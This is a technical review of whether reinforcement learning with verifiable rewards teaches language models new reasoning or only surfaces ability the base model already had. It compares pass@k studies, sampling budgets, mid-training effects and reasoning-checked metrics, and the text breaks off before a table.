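# How to tell new reasoning from ability a language model already had

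## What is being compared, and what "new" can mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. It is used to train "reasoning models", which write out a long solution before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was one of its first large applications, and DeepSeek's R1 was the first model with openly released weights to match o1. The gains can be large. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training nearly doubled the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its accuracy on a single attempt per problem rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students.

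Researchers disagree about whether such a model can now reason in ways it could not before, or had the ability all along and seldom showed it. They disagree partly because different papers use "new" to mean quite different things. To tell these meanings apart, we need to know what the training does.

### From pretraining to RLVR

Given some text, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on to the last token. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights so that, across an enormous body of text, the tokens that actually came next receive high probability. The result is the base model.

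A program generates text from the model by sampling: it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can give different outputs on different attempts. A model therefore has a success probability on each problem, which is the chance that one sampled output is correct. Experimenters can also adjust the probabilities before each draw. A temperature below 1 makes the likely tokens more likely, and truncation rules exclude the unlikely ones.

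Most of the text sampled from a reasoning model is chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before the final answer. Every later token depends on the steps already written, so an early mistake or a good first step can determine the rest of the output.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models after pretraining. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models used a second network to score outputs; RLVR puts a plain check in its place. One round goes like this:

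1. Take a batch of problems with known answers, or programming tasks with unit tests.
2. Sample several outputs for each problem from the model as it currently stands.
3. Run the check, which gives 1 to an output that passes and 0 to one that fails.
4. Adjust the weights so that the outputs that passed become more probable and the ones that failed less so.

Training repeats this for hundreds of rounds or more. In the most common variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the outputs for the same problem form a group, and the push on each output is set by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight outputs pass, each of the two gets a push of about +1.7 and each of the six failures gets about −0.6. The check looks only at the final answer, so the reasoning before it does not enter the reward, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable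 or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) stresses.

### Why anyone doubts that the reasoning is new

RLVR makes only the model's own outputs more probable, and nobody supplies worked solutions. In distillation, by contrast, a model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. If none of the samples for a problem passes, all the rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from that problem, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They drew 16 samples per problem in each round. At a success probability of one in ten thousand, that yields a passing output about once in 600 visits to the problem.

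In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate how an idealised form of the update changes the probabilities of a model's outputs on a single problem. If the correct outputs have total probability c, the update multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor, e^β / (1 − c + e^β·c), where β sets how much weight the reward gets relative to staying close to the starting model. The correct solutions therefore stay in the same proportions to each other. With c = 0.1 and e^β = 9, the factor is 5 and the success probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but an unusual solution that made up a thousandth of the correct outputs before the update still makes up a thousandth afterwards.

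This is the best short argument for the sceptics, but it is weaker than it seems because the idealised update treats each problem separately. A real network uses one set of weights for all problems, so practice on one changes the outputs on others. Under the idealised update, training can never lower the chance of at least one success in many samples. In published runs, however, the base model often overtakes the trained one when both get enough attempts, so spillover between problems can evidently do harm. It might equally raise the success rate on a problem that never produced a passing sample during training.

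A system that learns from its own attempts can still discover new things. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, began without human games and kept improving through its own play. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give two reasons why the parallel with language models may fail. First, the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of moves in Go, so a language model starting from scratch could not expect to earn a reward. Second, the model therefore has to start from pretraining, which makes sensible attempts likely, but attempts far from what pretraining suggests are mostly nonsense, earn nothing, and become rarer still. This plausibly explains why RLVR might stay close to what the pretrained model already does, but it doesn't prove that it must, so the question needs experiments.

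### Four claims

Someone who says that a trained model "reasons beyond" the model it came from may mean any of the following.

1. The zero-probability claim: before training, the solution had a probability of exactly zero.
2. The sampling claim: the solution was too improbable to appear within a stated number of samples.
3. The elicitation claim: no prompt, better sampling method or light tuning would have brought the solution out.
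4. The new-method claim: the method of solution is neither in the training text nor a simple combination of skills the model already had.

The zero-probability claim is almost never true. The last layer of the network produces a number z for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by dividing e^z for each token by the sum of e^z over all tokens. The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token has some probability at every position. Any finite text does too, because its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Wu and colleagues accept at the outset that, strictly speaking, a model's support (the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability) includes every finite text that the rules of generation permit. The trained model also uses a softmax, so it has the same support, and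 training can't add solutions to it or remove them.

Pretraining also discourages probabilities near zero. The penalty for each token in the training text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that models therefore give a little probability to words that hardly fit.

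The sampler creates one real exception. Top-p truncation keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and gives all others a probability of zero. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, the early model GPT-2 assigns 0.96 to "Trump" after "Donald" at the start of a document, so with p = 0.95 no other token can follow. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both sampled with p = 0.95, so some correct solutions may well have had a probability of exactly zero in their experiments. But anyone can switch truncation off, and it would be odd to call a solution new reasoning because the experimenter's sampler had blocked it.

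If every possible output has some probability, enough sampling will eventually produce any of them. Yue and colleagues note that even tokens drawn uniformly at random, without a model, would eventually form a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 100-token solution would take about 10^470 attempts. No one would say that the random generator can solve the problem. For the same reason, the claim that a base model can produce a solution is meaningful only with a stated number of attempts.

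The sampling claim fixes this by naming a budget, but the verdict can then depend on the budget. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53 percent chance of no successes in 128 samples, a common number in this literature. With 1,024 samples, that chance falls below 1 percent. Two papers using these budgets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and problem. Three of the tests bear on this claim. Comparing both models' success over many samples, at the same budget, tests it directly. Checking the reasoning behind right answers shows whether a rare success was a solution or a lucky guess. Showing that the starting model never produces a solution tests the strictest form of the claim, and requires deriving an upper limit on the success probability from a run of failures.

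Even once the sampling claim is established, its significance is disputed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, hold that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. Their main example shows how much the conclusion can depend on that definition. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, the model completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, which will usually mean zero successes in 128 samples. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model succeeds about 17 percent of the time, so it now regularly solves a problem that had seemed out of reach. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. A sceptic can accept every number and reply that the model has only learned to make fewer mistakes. Both are right by their own definitions,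 so it helps to keep the sampling claim separate from the other two.

The elicitation claim is more demanding than the sampling claim. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, and plain sampling from one fixed prompt is only one rather weak way to do it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), a position paper, defines a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, optimisation and divergence from the original model. Training that only makes these behaviours more reliable counts as elicitation, while creation requires extending that support. Imitation and reinforcement could each do either, so the name of the training method doesn't determine which has occurred. Under this definition, the elicitation claim needs a budget as much as the sampling claim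 does, because without a limit on the "light tuning", one could tune the base model into anything.

A small intervention can sometimes greatly improve a base model's accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of every answer from the base model Olmo-3-7B, so that it began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Accuracy rose from 42 to 78 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems. The version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 percent, so its average score on that benchmark cannot support the elicitation claim.

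A claim that no prompt would have worked is a universal negative, so experiments can refute it but not prove it. Researchers try to refute it by giving the starting model its best chance to succeed. Comparing the two models' internal features can help show whether training built something that the starting model lacked and that prompting could not have drawn out. Rebuilding the trained model from the starting model's parts also provides evidence, since a gain that researchers can reproduce from existing parts was already there to elicit.

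The new-method claim compares a method with the training text and the skills the model got from it, while the other three claims compare the trained model with the starting model. If a base model produces an original method once in a thousand samples, the method is new even though reinforcement learning did not create it. Training might also change the model without producing a new method, for example by letting it reliably carry out a textbook procedure that no prompt could elicit from the base model. Anyone who claims that RLVR produces new reasoning in the full sense needs the new-method claim together with the sampling claim or, better, the elicitation claim.

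The new-method claim is also the hardest to pin down, because of the words "simple combination". Nearly every human proof combines known steps. Sun and colleagues use a distinction from Margaret Boden's work on creativity to sort unfamiliar tasks by the kind of step they require. An exploratory task extends a known skill, for example from hexagons to octagons; a compositional task combines skills the model learned separately; and a transformative task requires an unconventional solution. Only success on a transformative task would clearly satisfy the new-method claim. People will disagree about compositional success, and no available definition establishes where a combination stops being simple.

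Tests in domains that pretraining did not cover help show whether the method could have come from the training text, which is the first half of the claim. Solutions to open problems also help, because nobody had written them down for a model to read. Separating new combinations from more reliable steps bears on the second half.

### Which model counts as the starting point

To tell whether reasoning is new, one must know which model the trained model is being compared with. The natural choice is the pure base model, and DeepSeek's R1 work made it popular to run reinforcement learning directly on one, a set-up known as "zero" training. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, but much of the literature uses other starting points. Yue and colleagues used base models for mathematics, but for programming they compared trained models with an instruction-tuned model (one trained further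 to follow requests) and a distilled one, because open projects find zero training unstable in that domain. Tulu 3 applied RLVR only after a round of training on human preferences. Sun and colleagues began from an instruction-tuned model, which they call the "reference model".

The term "base model" makes it easy to miss training that a model has already had. The main "base model" in *The Invisible Leash* is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from the written reasoning of the far larger R1. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) call two instruction-tuned models "base models". Their experiments in Q, a rare programming language, started from a model with extra pretraining on Q.

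Each of these choices is reasonable. To measure what one run of reinforcement learning added, the right comparison is with the model it began from, but the result can't be assumed to hold for other starting models. A finding that RLVR adds little to a distilled model is weak evidence of what it adds to a base model, because distillation may already have supplied what the model would otherwise have had to learn through RLVR. Distillation may also leave no room for a gain to show. Wu and colleagues observe that a starting model which already solves nearly every question leaves few to discover. In an extreme case from their data, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters solved all 30 problems of AIME 2025 within 8,192 samples, so new reasoning could not have raised its score at that sample count.

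Even a model released as a base may not be one in the old sense, because many developers now add a stage called mid-training at the end of pretraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as training on typically 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, heavy in mathematics, science and code, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The guide also reports that one recipe produced strong gains on Qwen models, whose mid-training is dense in reasoning, and failed entirely on Llama models, which lack such mid-training. That contrast doesn't always hold, since Zhang and colleagues raised a small Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 46 to 59 percent. Still, mid-training clearly matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments on synthetic tasks that mid-training followed by reinforcement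 learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest unfamiliar problems, using the same amount of computing.

Mid-training text can include reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions, hesitations included, often written by other models. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these traces by tracking how often models use the word "wait", which reasoning models write when they stop to reconsider. OLMo-3, an openly documented model, used it 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main pretraining stage and 4.03 times after mid-training. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.1 to 35.7 percent over the same period, before any reinforcement learning. MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, two other base models whose developers disclose using reasoning data, use the word about as often as OLMo-3 did after mid-training.

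Wang, Dravid and colleagues examined OLMo-3's training data and found synthetic reasoning traces, 83 percent of which begin with "Okay". The model's accuracy rose steeply when they put that same word at the start of an answer. So when an experiment finds that this base model "could already reason", the ability may well come from traces that its developers added during mid-training rather than from ordinary web text.

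For most models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included reasoning traces. The absence of "wait" from a model's output is weak evidence that it didn't, because one model that Kou and colleagues examined had certainly learned from reasoning traces and yet mostly wrote "but" and "perhaps" instead. The Qwen3 base models, which much of this research uses, rarely write "wait". Alibaba's report on them mentions a pretraining stage with more reasoning and synthetic data, but Kou and colleagues could not tell from the report whether that data included reasoning traces.

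## Comparing success over many samples

Researchers can test the sampling claim by giving the starting model and the trained model the same problems, drawing the same number of outputs from each, and counting the problems each solves at least once. If the starting model catches up with enough attempts, training has mostly made rare solutions common. If it never catches up, training may have added new reasoning ability.

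The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts, and pass@k is the average of this chance over the problems.

Drawing exactly k outputs per problem gives a noisy figure, so experimenters draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k for that problem as

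1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k outputs that contain no correct one. Since every such set is a fair sample of k attempts, the estimate is right on average, which is what statisticians mean by "unbiased". If one output in ten is correct, half of all sets of five include it, and the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.41 instead, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

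At k = n there is only one set of samples to choose, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. The right-hand end of a published curve, which most of the dispute is about, is therefore often a count of problems solved at least once.

### How two curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.05 per sample. After training, the model solves 60 of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 40. Pass@1 has risen from 5 to 54 percent. But the base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.95^k, which approaches 100 percent as k grows, while the trained model's can't exceed 60 percent. The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 18, where its pass@k is 60.3 percent, up from 58.2 percent at k = 17.

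This model is ten times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but it no longer solves 40 problems that the base model solves in one attempt out of twenty.

### The experiments that started the argument

Yue and colleagues ran the comparison mostly on models that other groups had trained and released. In mathematics, they took Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 (the numbers give parameters in billions). They compared each with the version trained by SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applies GRPO directly to base models. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with strong AIME scores. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 AIME problems from 2024. In programming, they tested DeepCoder-14B and CodeR1-Zero, a 7B model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. For problems with images,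 they trained a 7B Qwen model on geometry themselves.

Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6, top-p truncation at 0.95 and usually a limit of 16,384 tokens per output. They left out the few solved examples that researchers often show a base model first, so that both models faced the same conditions. They drew 1,024 outputs per problem on the small competition sets and usually 128 on the larger ones.

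The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The models that were especially strong on AIME started nearly 30 points above their base models but still ended below them. The pattern was the same on programming and image problems.

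Yue and colleagues then compared results problem by problem. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved more of the Minerva problems almost every time and solved fewer of them only one time in five or ten, as one would expect. But the number it never solved also grew. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

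They also followed one GRPO run on 2,000 competition-level problems from Omni-MATH. Pass@1 rose from 9.9 percent before training to 26.1 after 150 steps and 42.5 after 450, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 66.3 and then to 64.3. On 821 held-out problems, pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9.

They concluded that the trained model's reasoning stays within the bounds of the base model's. They supported this with a comparison of six training algorithms, all of which left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. But in the same comparison, at k = 256, three of the six algorithms scored slightly above the base model on the held-out problems, and all six did on MATH-500. The GRPO figures come from the 150-step checkpoint, so in this set-up the base model gained a clear lead only when training continued past that point.

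### Can the test detect expansion?

If the base model always won, the test couldn't distinguish models that had gained new abilities from those that hadn't. Yue and colleagues therefore included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which should have gained new abilities because it was distilled from the far larger R1. Its curve stayed well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, over the whole range, which shows that pass@k can detect new abilities when a model gains them.

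This is a rather easy case, though, because R1 is a much stronger model and its traces changed the student a great deal. The result for the distilled model doesn't show whether the test would detect a gain of one problem in a hundred.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) reports a finer check. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and one pool of 8,000 problems, Chen Yang trained four models with GRPO and one by imitation on the 1,405 problems that came with reference solutions. The evaluation used 3,000 new problems, with 4,096 samples on each of the 700 hardest. The imitation model led the base model at every k up to 4,096, where its lead was 24 problems. The GRPO models fell behind the base model between k = 178 and k = 234 and were 10 to 17 problems behind at k = 4,096, although only one of the four crossovers was statistically secure. With this many problems, the test can detect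 a gain of less than one percentage point.

### Settings that move the curves

The result depends on how the experimenter samples. Training makes a model's outputs less varied, so at the same temperature the trained model explores less than the base model. This loss of variety explains at most part of the base model's advantage at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy, a measure of how spread out its token choices are, matched the base model's. On AMC23, another competition set, that meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model did slightly better than before but still fell short of the base model.

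Top-p truncation could also hide solutions. Chen Yang tested ProRL-1.5B, a model trained for an unusually long time, on 22 problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts but its starting model had solved. Even with 4,352 samples per problem, nearly half of them drawn without truncation, ProRL solved only 9 of the 22, so the sampler is unlikely to explain the other 13 failures.

Yue and colleagues tested the SimpleRL-Zoo pairs with the prompt used in training, which probably favours the trained model. We have already seen that a base model can gain a lot from a better opening, so a prompt that suits it better would most likely raise the base curve and make the two curves cross at a smaller number of samples.

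A limit on output length can favor either model, because an output that hits the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and the two models hit it at different rates. Chen Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained on competition mathematics, with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits. At 8,000 tokens, the starting model hit the limit in 31 percent of its outputs, against 12 percent for the trained model, and the curves didn't cross. At 16,000 they crossed, but by too little to rule out chance. At 32,000, where few outputs were cut short, the crossover was statistically clear. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models hit the limit more often than their starting model and trailed it at every k.

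Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found the same effect at k = 1 in 20 released models whose starting models already wrote long chains of thought. On problems where training had helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68 percent and their starting models 44 percent. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80 percent. The trained models' apparent gain in reasoning came largely from finishing within the token limit. This matters much less for the Qwen2.5 pairs from SimpleRL-Zoo, because fewer than 2 percent of their outputs were cut short even at 8,000 tokens.

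Yue and colleagues also tested two changes to training. Raising the number of outputs per problem in each round from 8 to 32 improved pass@k a little, but the base model still overtook the trained one. That run lasted only 220 steps and had not converged. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising if one expects the penalty to preserve what the base model could do.

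### How many problems it takes

Most of these comparisons use few problems. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes one that cost about three dollars. For each of 30 mathematics problems, Verma drew 64 samples from Qwen3-14B and 64 from a version of it trained for 200 steps. The starting model solved 20 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

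The difference between 20 and 19 is a single problem, and a repeat with new samples could easily reverse it. The absence of new solutions is only slightly stronger evidence. If training had made a quarter of such unsolved problems solvable, there would still be about a 6 percent chance (0.75^10) of seeing none among ten. For problems of this kind in general, 0 gained and 1 lost out of 30 is compatible with training making up to about 9 percent of them newly solvable, or up to about 15 percent no longer solvable.

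Verma used the result to cancel a longer training run. That was a defensible financial decision, because the run was expensive and nothing in the cheap test suggested it would be worth the money. But the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, and Verma calls it only "decisive for our stack". It also can't show what longer training would have done.

Larger benchmarks help, but the curves can still mislead. The estimates at k = 100 and k = 101 come from the same outputs, so they rise and fall together, and a long stretch where the difference between two models is below zero may reflect one piece of bad luck. Chen Yang addresses this by taking the difference between the models on each problem. The method repeatedly gives every problem a random weight and recomputes the whole difference curve, then uses the spread of these curves to build a band that should contain the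 true curve at all k together in 95 percent of cases. A crossover counts as established only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

Chen Yang applied this test to the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems with 128 samples each. All four curves crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7B model's crossover passed the test, by less than a tenth of a point, and it no longer passed after a correction for the number of models tested.

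This weakens the original evidence but does not overturn it. The test often misses real losses of one or two points. For ProRL at a 16,000-token limit, 1,000 problems with 256 samples each gave only a 21 percent chance of detecting the estimated loss. The retest also left out Minerva, where the 32B base model's 9-point lead was several times larger than any gap in question here.

Adding problems improves such a comparison more than adding samples per problem, because extra samples reduce only the noise within each problem, while extra problems also average out the differences between them. Chen Yang calculates that, with about a million outputs on DeepScaleR, testing 4,000 problems with 128 samples each would reveal the loss 88 percent of the time, compared with only 49 percent for 1,000 problems with 512 samples each.

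However, measuring success within k attempts requires at least k samples per problem. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving one problem and a one in a hundred thousand chance of solving another, it will usually fail at both in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, it solves the first with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.04. When Chen Yang extrapolated from 256 samples to 4,096, the best estimate put the imitation model behind its base model, but the imitation model was actually ahead.

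### Lost problems and gained ones

Even a well-established crossover shows only that the trained model lost more problems than it gained. If the earlier example also included 20 problems that the base model never solves and the trained model solves with probability 0.9, the base model would overtake at k = 32 instead of 18. It would still end up ahead, solving 100 of the 120 problems to the trained model's 80. Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude that training had taught the model nothing new, even though it had taught the model to solve those 20 problems.

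To see this, one needs to know which problems each model solved. In the table below, "lost" means that only the starting model solved the problem, and "gained" means that only the trained model did. All four Chen Yang rows come from one set of 1,060 competition problems at a 32,000-token limit, and their gains are calculated from the reported losses and the gap at k = 128. The last row is from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27B model to write formal specifications of what a program should do.

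| Comparison | Problems | Samples | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on AIME24 | 30 | up to 1,024 | 4 | 0 |
| Verma, Qwen3-14B | 30 | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| Chen Yang, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,060 | 128 | 33 | 12 |
| Chen Yang, ProRL-1.5B | 1,060 | 128 | 33 | 11 |
| Chen Yang, Skywork-OR1-7B | 1,060 | 128 | 22 | 21 |
| Chen Yang, AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 1,060 | 128 | 14 | 22 |
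| *AuXSpec*, 27B | 300 | 256 | 1 | 33 |

The two small comparisons found no gains, and every larger one found some, though few in mathematics. Wu and colleagues compared six pairs of models from 1.5B to 14B and likewise found that the trained model could still solve about 93 to 99 percent of the problems the starting model could, and that losses outnumbered gains. Newly solved questions made up 0.7 percent of the trained model's successes in mathematics and 3.6 percent outside it. The specification model is the clear exception. Its starting model had already learned the task by imitation, and with 256 samples it still scored lower than the trained model did with 8. The gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points as the number of samples for each model rose from 128 to 256, partly because the trained model had almost no problems left to solve.

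Whether a problem counts as "gained" or "lost" depends partly on chance. A problem that a model solves on average once in 500 attempts will probably go unsolved in 256, but a second batch of 256 from the same model would solve it with probability 0.4. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that 226 of 538 problems unsolved in 256 base samples became solvable after training on a staged curriculum. That number should be compared with how many of the 538 the base model would solve in a fresh batch of 256.

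The problem is severe with fewer samples. Shan Yang counted a problem as gained when the starting model had failed all eight attempts, and found 144 such cases in physics. Only about five still counted as gains after resampling and a reading of the solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered them wrongly when it always picked the likeliest token, and correctly after training. But the base model answered each of the 29 correctly at least once in 64 samples. Lucky guesses could explain some of those correct answers, but are unlikely to explain all of them.

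On each of two AIME problems, ProRL's starting model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the lost problems among Chen Yang's 1,060, the trained models finished their solutions normally but kept reaching the same wrong answer, which in half the cases was also the starting model's most common wrong answer. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) gives at least a partial explanation for such losses. Problems that the model often solves supply most of the successes and so most of the learning signal, and the resulting updates lower the probability of correct solutions to other problems. If that probability falls far enough for a problem, the model stops solving it during training, which leaves no correct solutions to reinforce.

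### Longer training and other recipes

Verma's cancelled run would have tested whether more training eventually brings gains. Several groups have found that longer training with the standard method instead lowers success over many samples. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the same problems. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

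Their per-problem records show a pattern hidden by the total: some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number stopped being solved later. They explain that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has an almost 100% chance of solving it within 256. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it can still make the model worse at other problems.

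So they trained only on problems where all eight outputs had failed, using a rule that penalises each failure directly, because GRPO gives no training signal for such a group. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training only makes the model less likely to repeat its mistakes, without showing it a correct solution to the problem in that round. A sceptic could say that this uncovers solutions the mistakes had been crowding out. Even so, the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning must narrow what a model can solve.

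Other changes to the training recipe have had similar effects. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 base models for 1,000 steps with a different objective and improved pass@k over the base model in 7 of 8 settings. In the curriculum experiments, ordinary RLVR ended slightly below the base model at k = 256 on average, while the staged version produced the 226 new solutions. The starting model matters too. *ReCo* (2026) found that GRPO left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well below its starting point on all five mathematics benchmarks. By contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K.

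Model size alone doesn't explain which models show losses. In Chen Yang's cleanest comparison, the curves crossed for both 1.5B models and neither 7B model showed a supported loss, but the 1.5B and 7B models also differ in their training. Wu and colleagues found net losses at 14B. The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, so how the curves behave for much larger models is unknown.

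### Agents that act over many turns

Yue and colleagues suggested that training might extend a model's abilities further if the model could act, see the result and try again. Two studies from 2026 support this. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools over several turns. In one of its three task categories, the results reversed the usual pattern. The base model was slightly ahead at k = 1, but the trained model overtook it near k = 4 and led by 0.81 to 0.77 at k = 64. The gap is small, but it was widening at large k, where a gain from reliability alone should shrink.

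Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, likewise found trained agents ahead at every k on tasks that included programming, database queries and a simple navigation game. However, agents can be limited in the number of turns they take as well as the number of attempts. With eight attempts per task and few turns allowed, the trained agents' lead shrank, and the base model was ahead on some tasks.

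The step-by-step measurements suggest why. In the same situation, the trained agent chose a better next action than the base model in only 47 percent of cases in programming and 43 percent in the navigation game, but in about two thirds of cases right after a mistake. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained agent's individual actions, but it assigned far lower probability than the trained model did to long successful sequences of them. An agent can therefore complete tasks that its base model practically never completes, using actions that the base model would often have taken.

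## Ruling out right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. In mathematics, a model can therefore score by guessing, and at least one guess is more likely to be right when the model gets more samples. If the base model gets a larger share of its right answers by luck than the trained model does, its lead at large k may be weak evidence of better reasoning.

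Guessing can solve many AIME problems if a model gets enough attempts. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct answer in k guesses is 1 − 0.999^k, which is 12 percent at k = 128 and 64 percent at k = 1,024. A program that picked numbers at random would solve an average of 19 of 30 AIME problems in 1,024 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model whose AIME24 results Yue and colleagues list problem by problem, solved 23. Language models don't guess uniformly, however. A model's chance of guessing correctly is higher if it correctly narrows the answer to small numbers, and lower if it repeats the same wrong number hundreds of times.

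The problem gets worse when there are fewer possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values, and the model solved all of them with 8,192 samples per question. They propose measuring the share of problems on which a model's success probability is at least τ, a threshold the experimenter chooses. On questions unlike those used in training, the starting model's pass@k was well ahead of its trained versions' at large k, but its score on the new measure dropped sharply once τ reached 0.025. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1,024, the average τ under these weights is about 0.001, which is the success rate of a blind guess on AIME.

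A threshold removes guesses, but it also removes soundly reasoned solutions that a model finds once in a thousand attempts, and the sampling claim is about those solutions. To keep them and still exclude guesses, someone has to check the reasoning.

### Counting only approved reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if its answer is right and a judge approves its chain of thought. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model instructed to look for calculation errors, invalid inferences, misused concepts and missing steps. It checked each chain three times, and the paper reports separate results for requiring one approval, a majority, or all three.

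Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, one of the trained models that had ended below its base model in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The base model again caught up when only final answers were graded, but when the reasoning also had to be judged correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The result was the same with two other judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The table counts problems at k = 1,024, using the majority verdicts from gpt-oss-120b that Wen and colleagues published for each problem.

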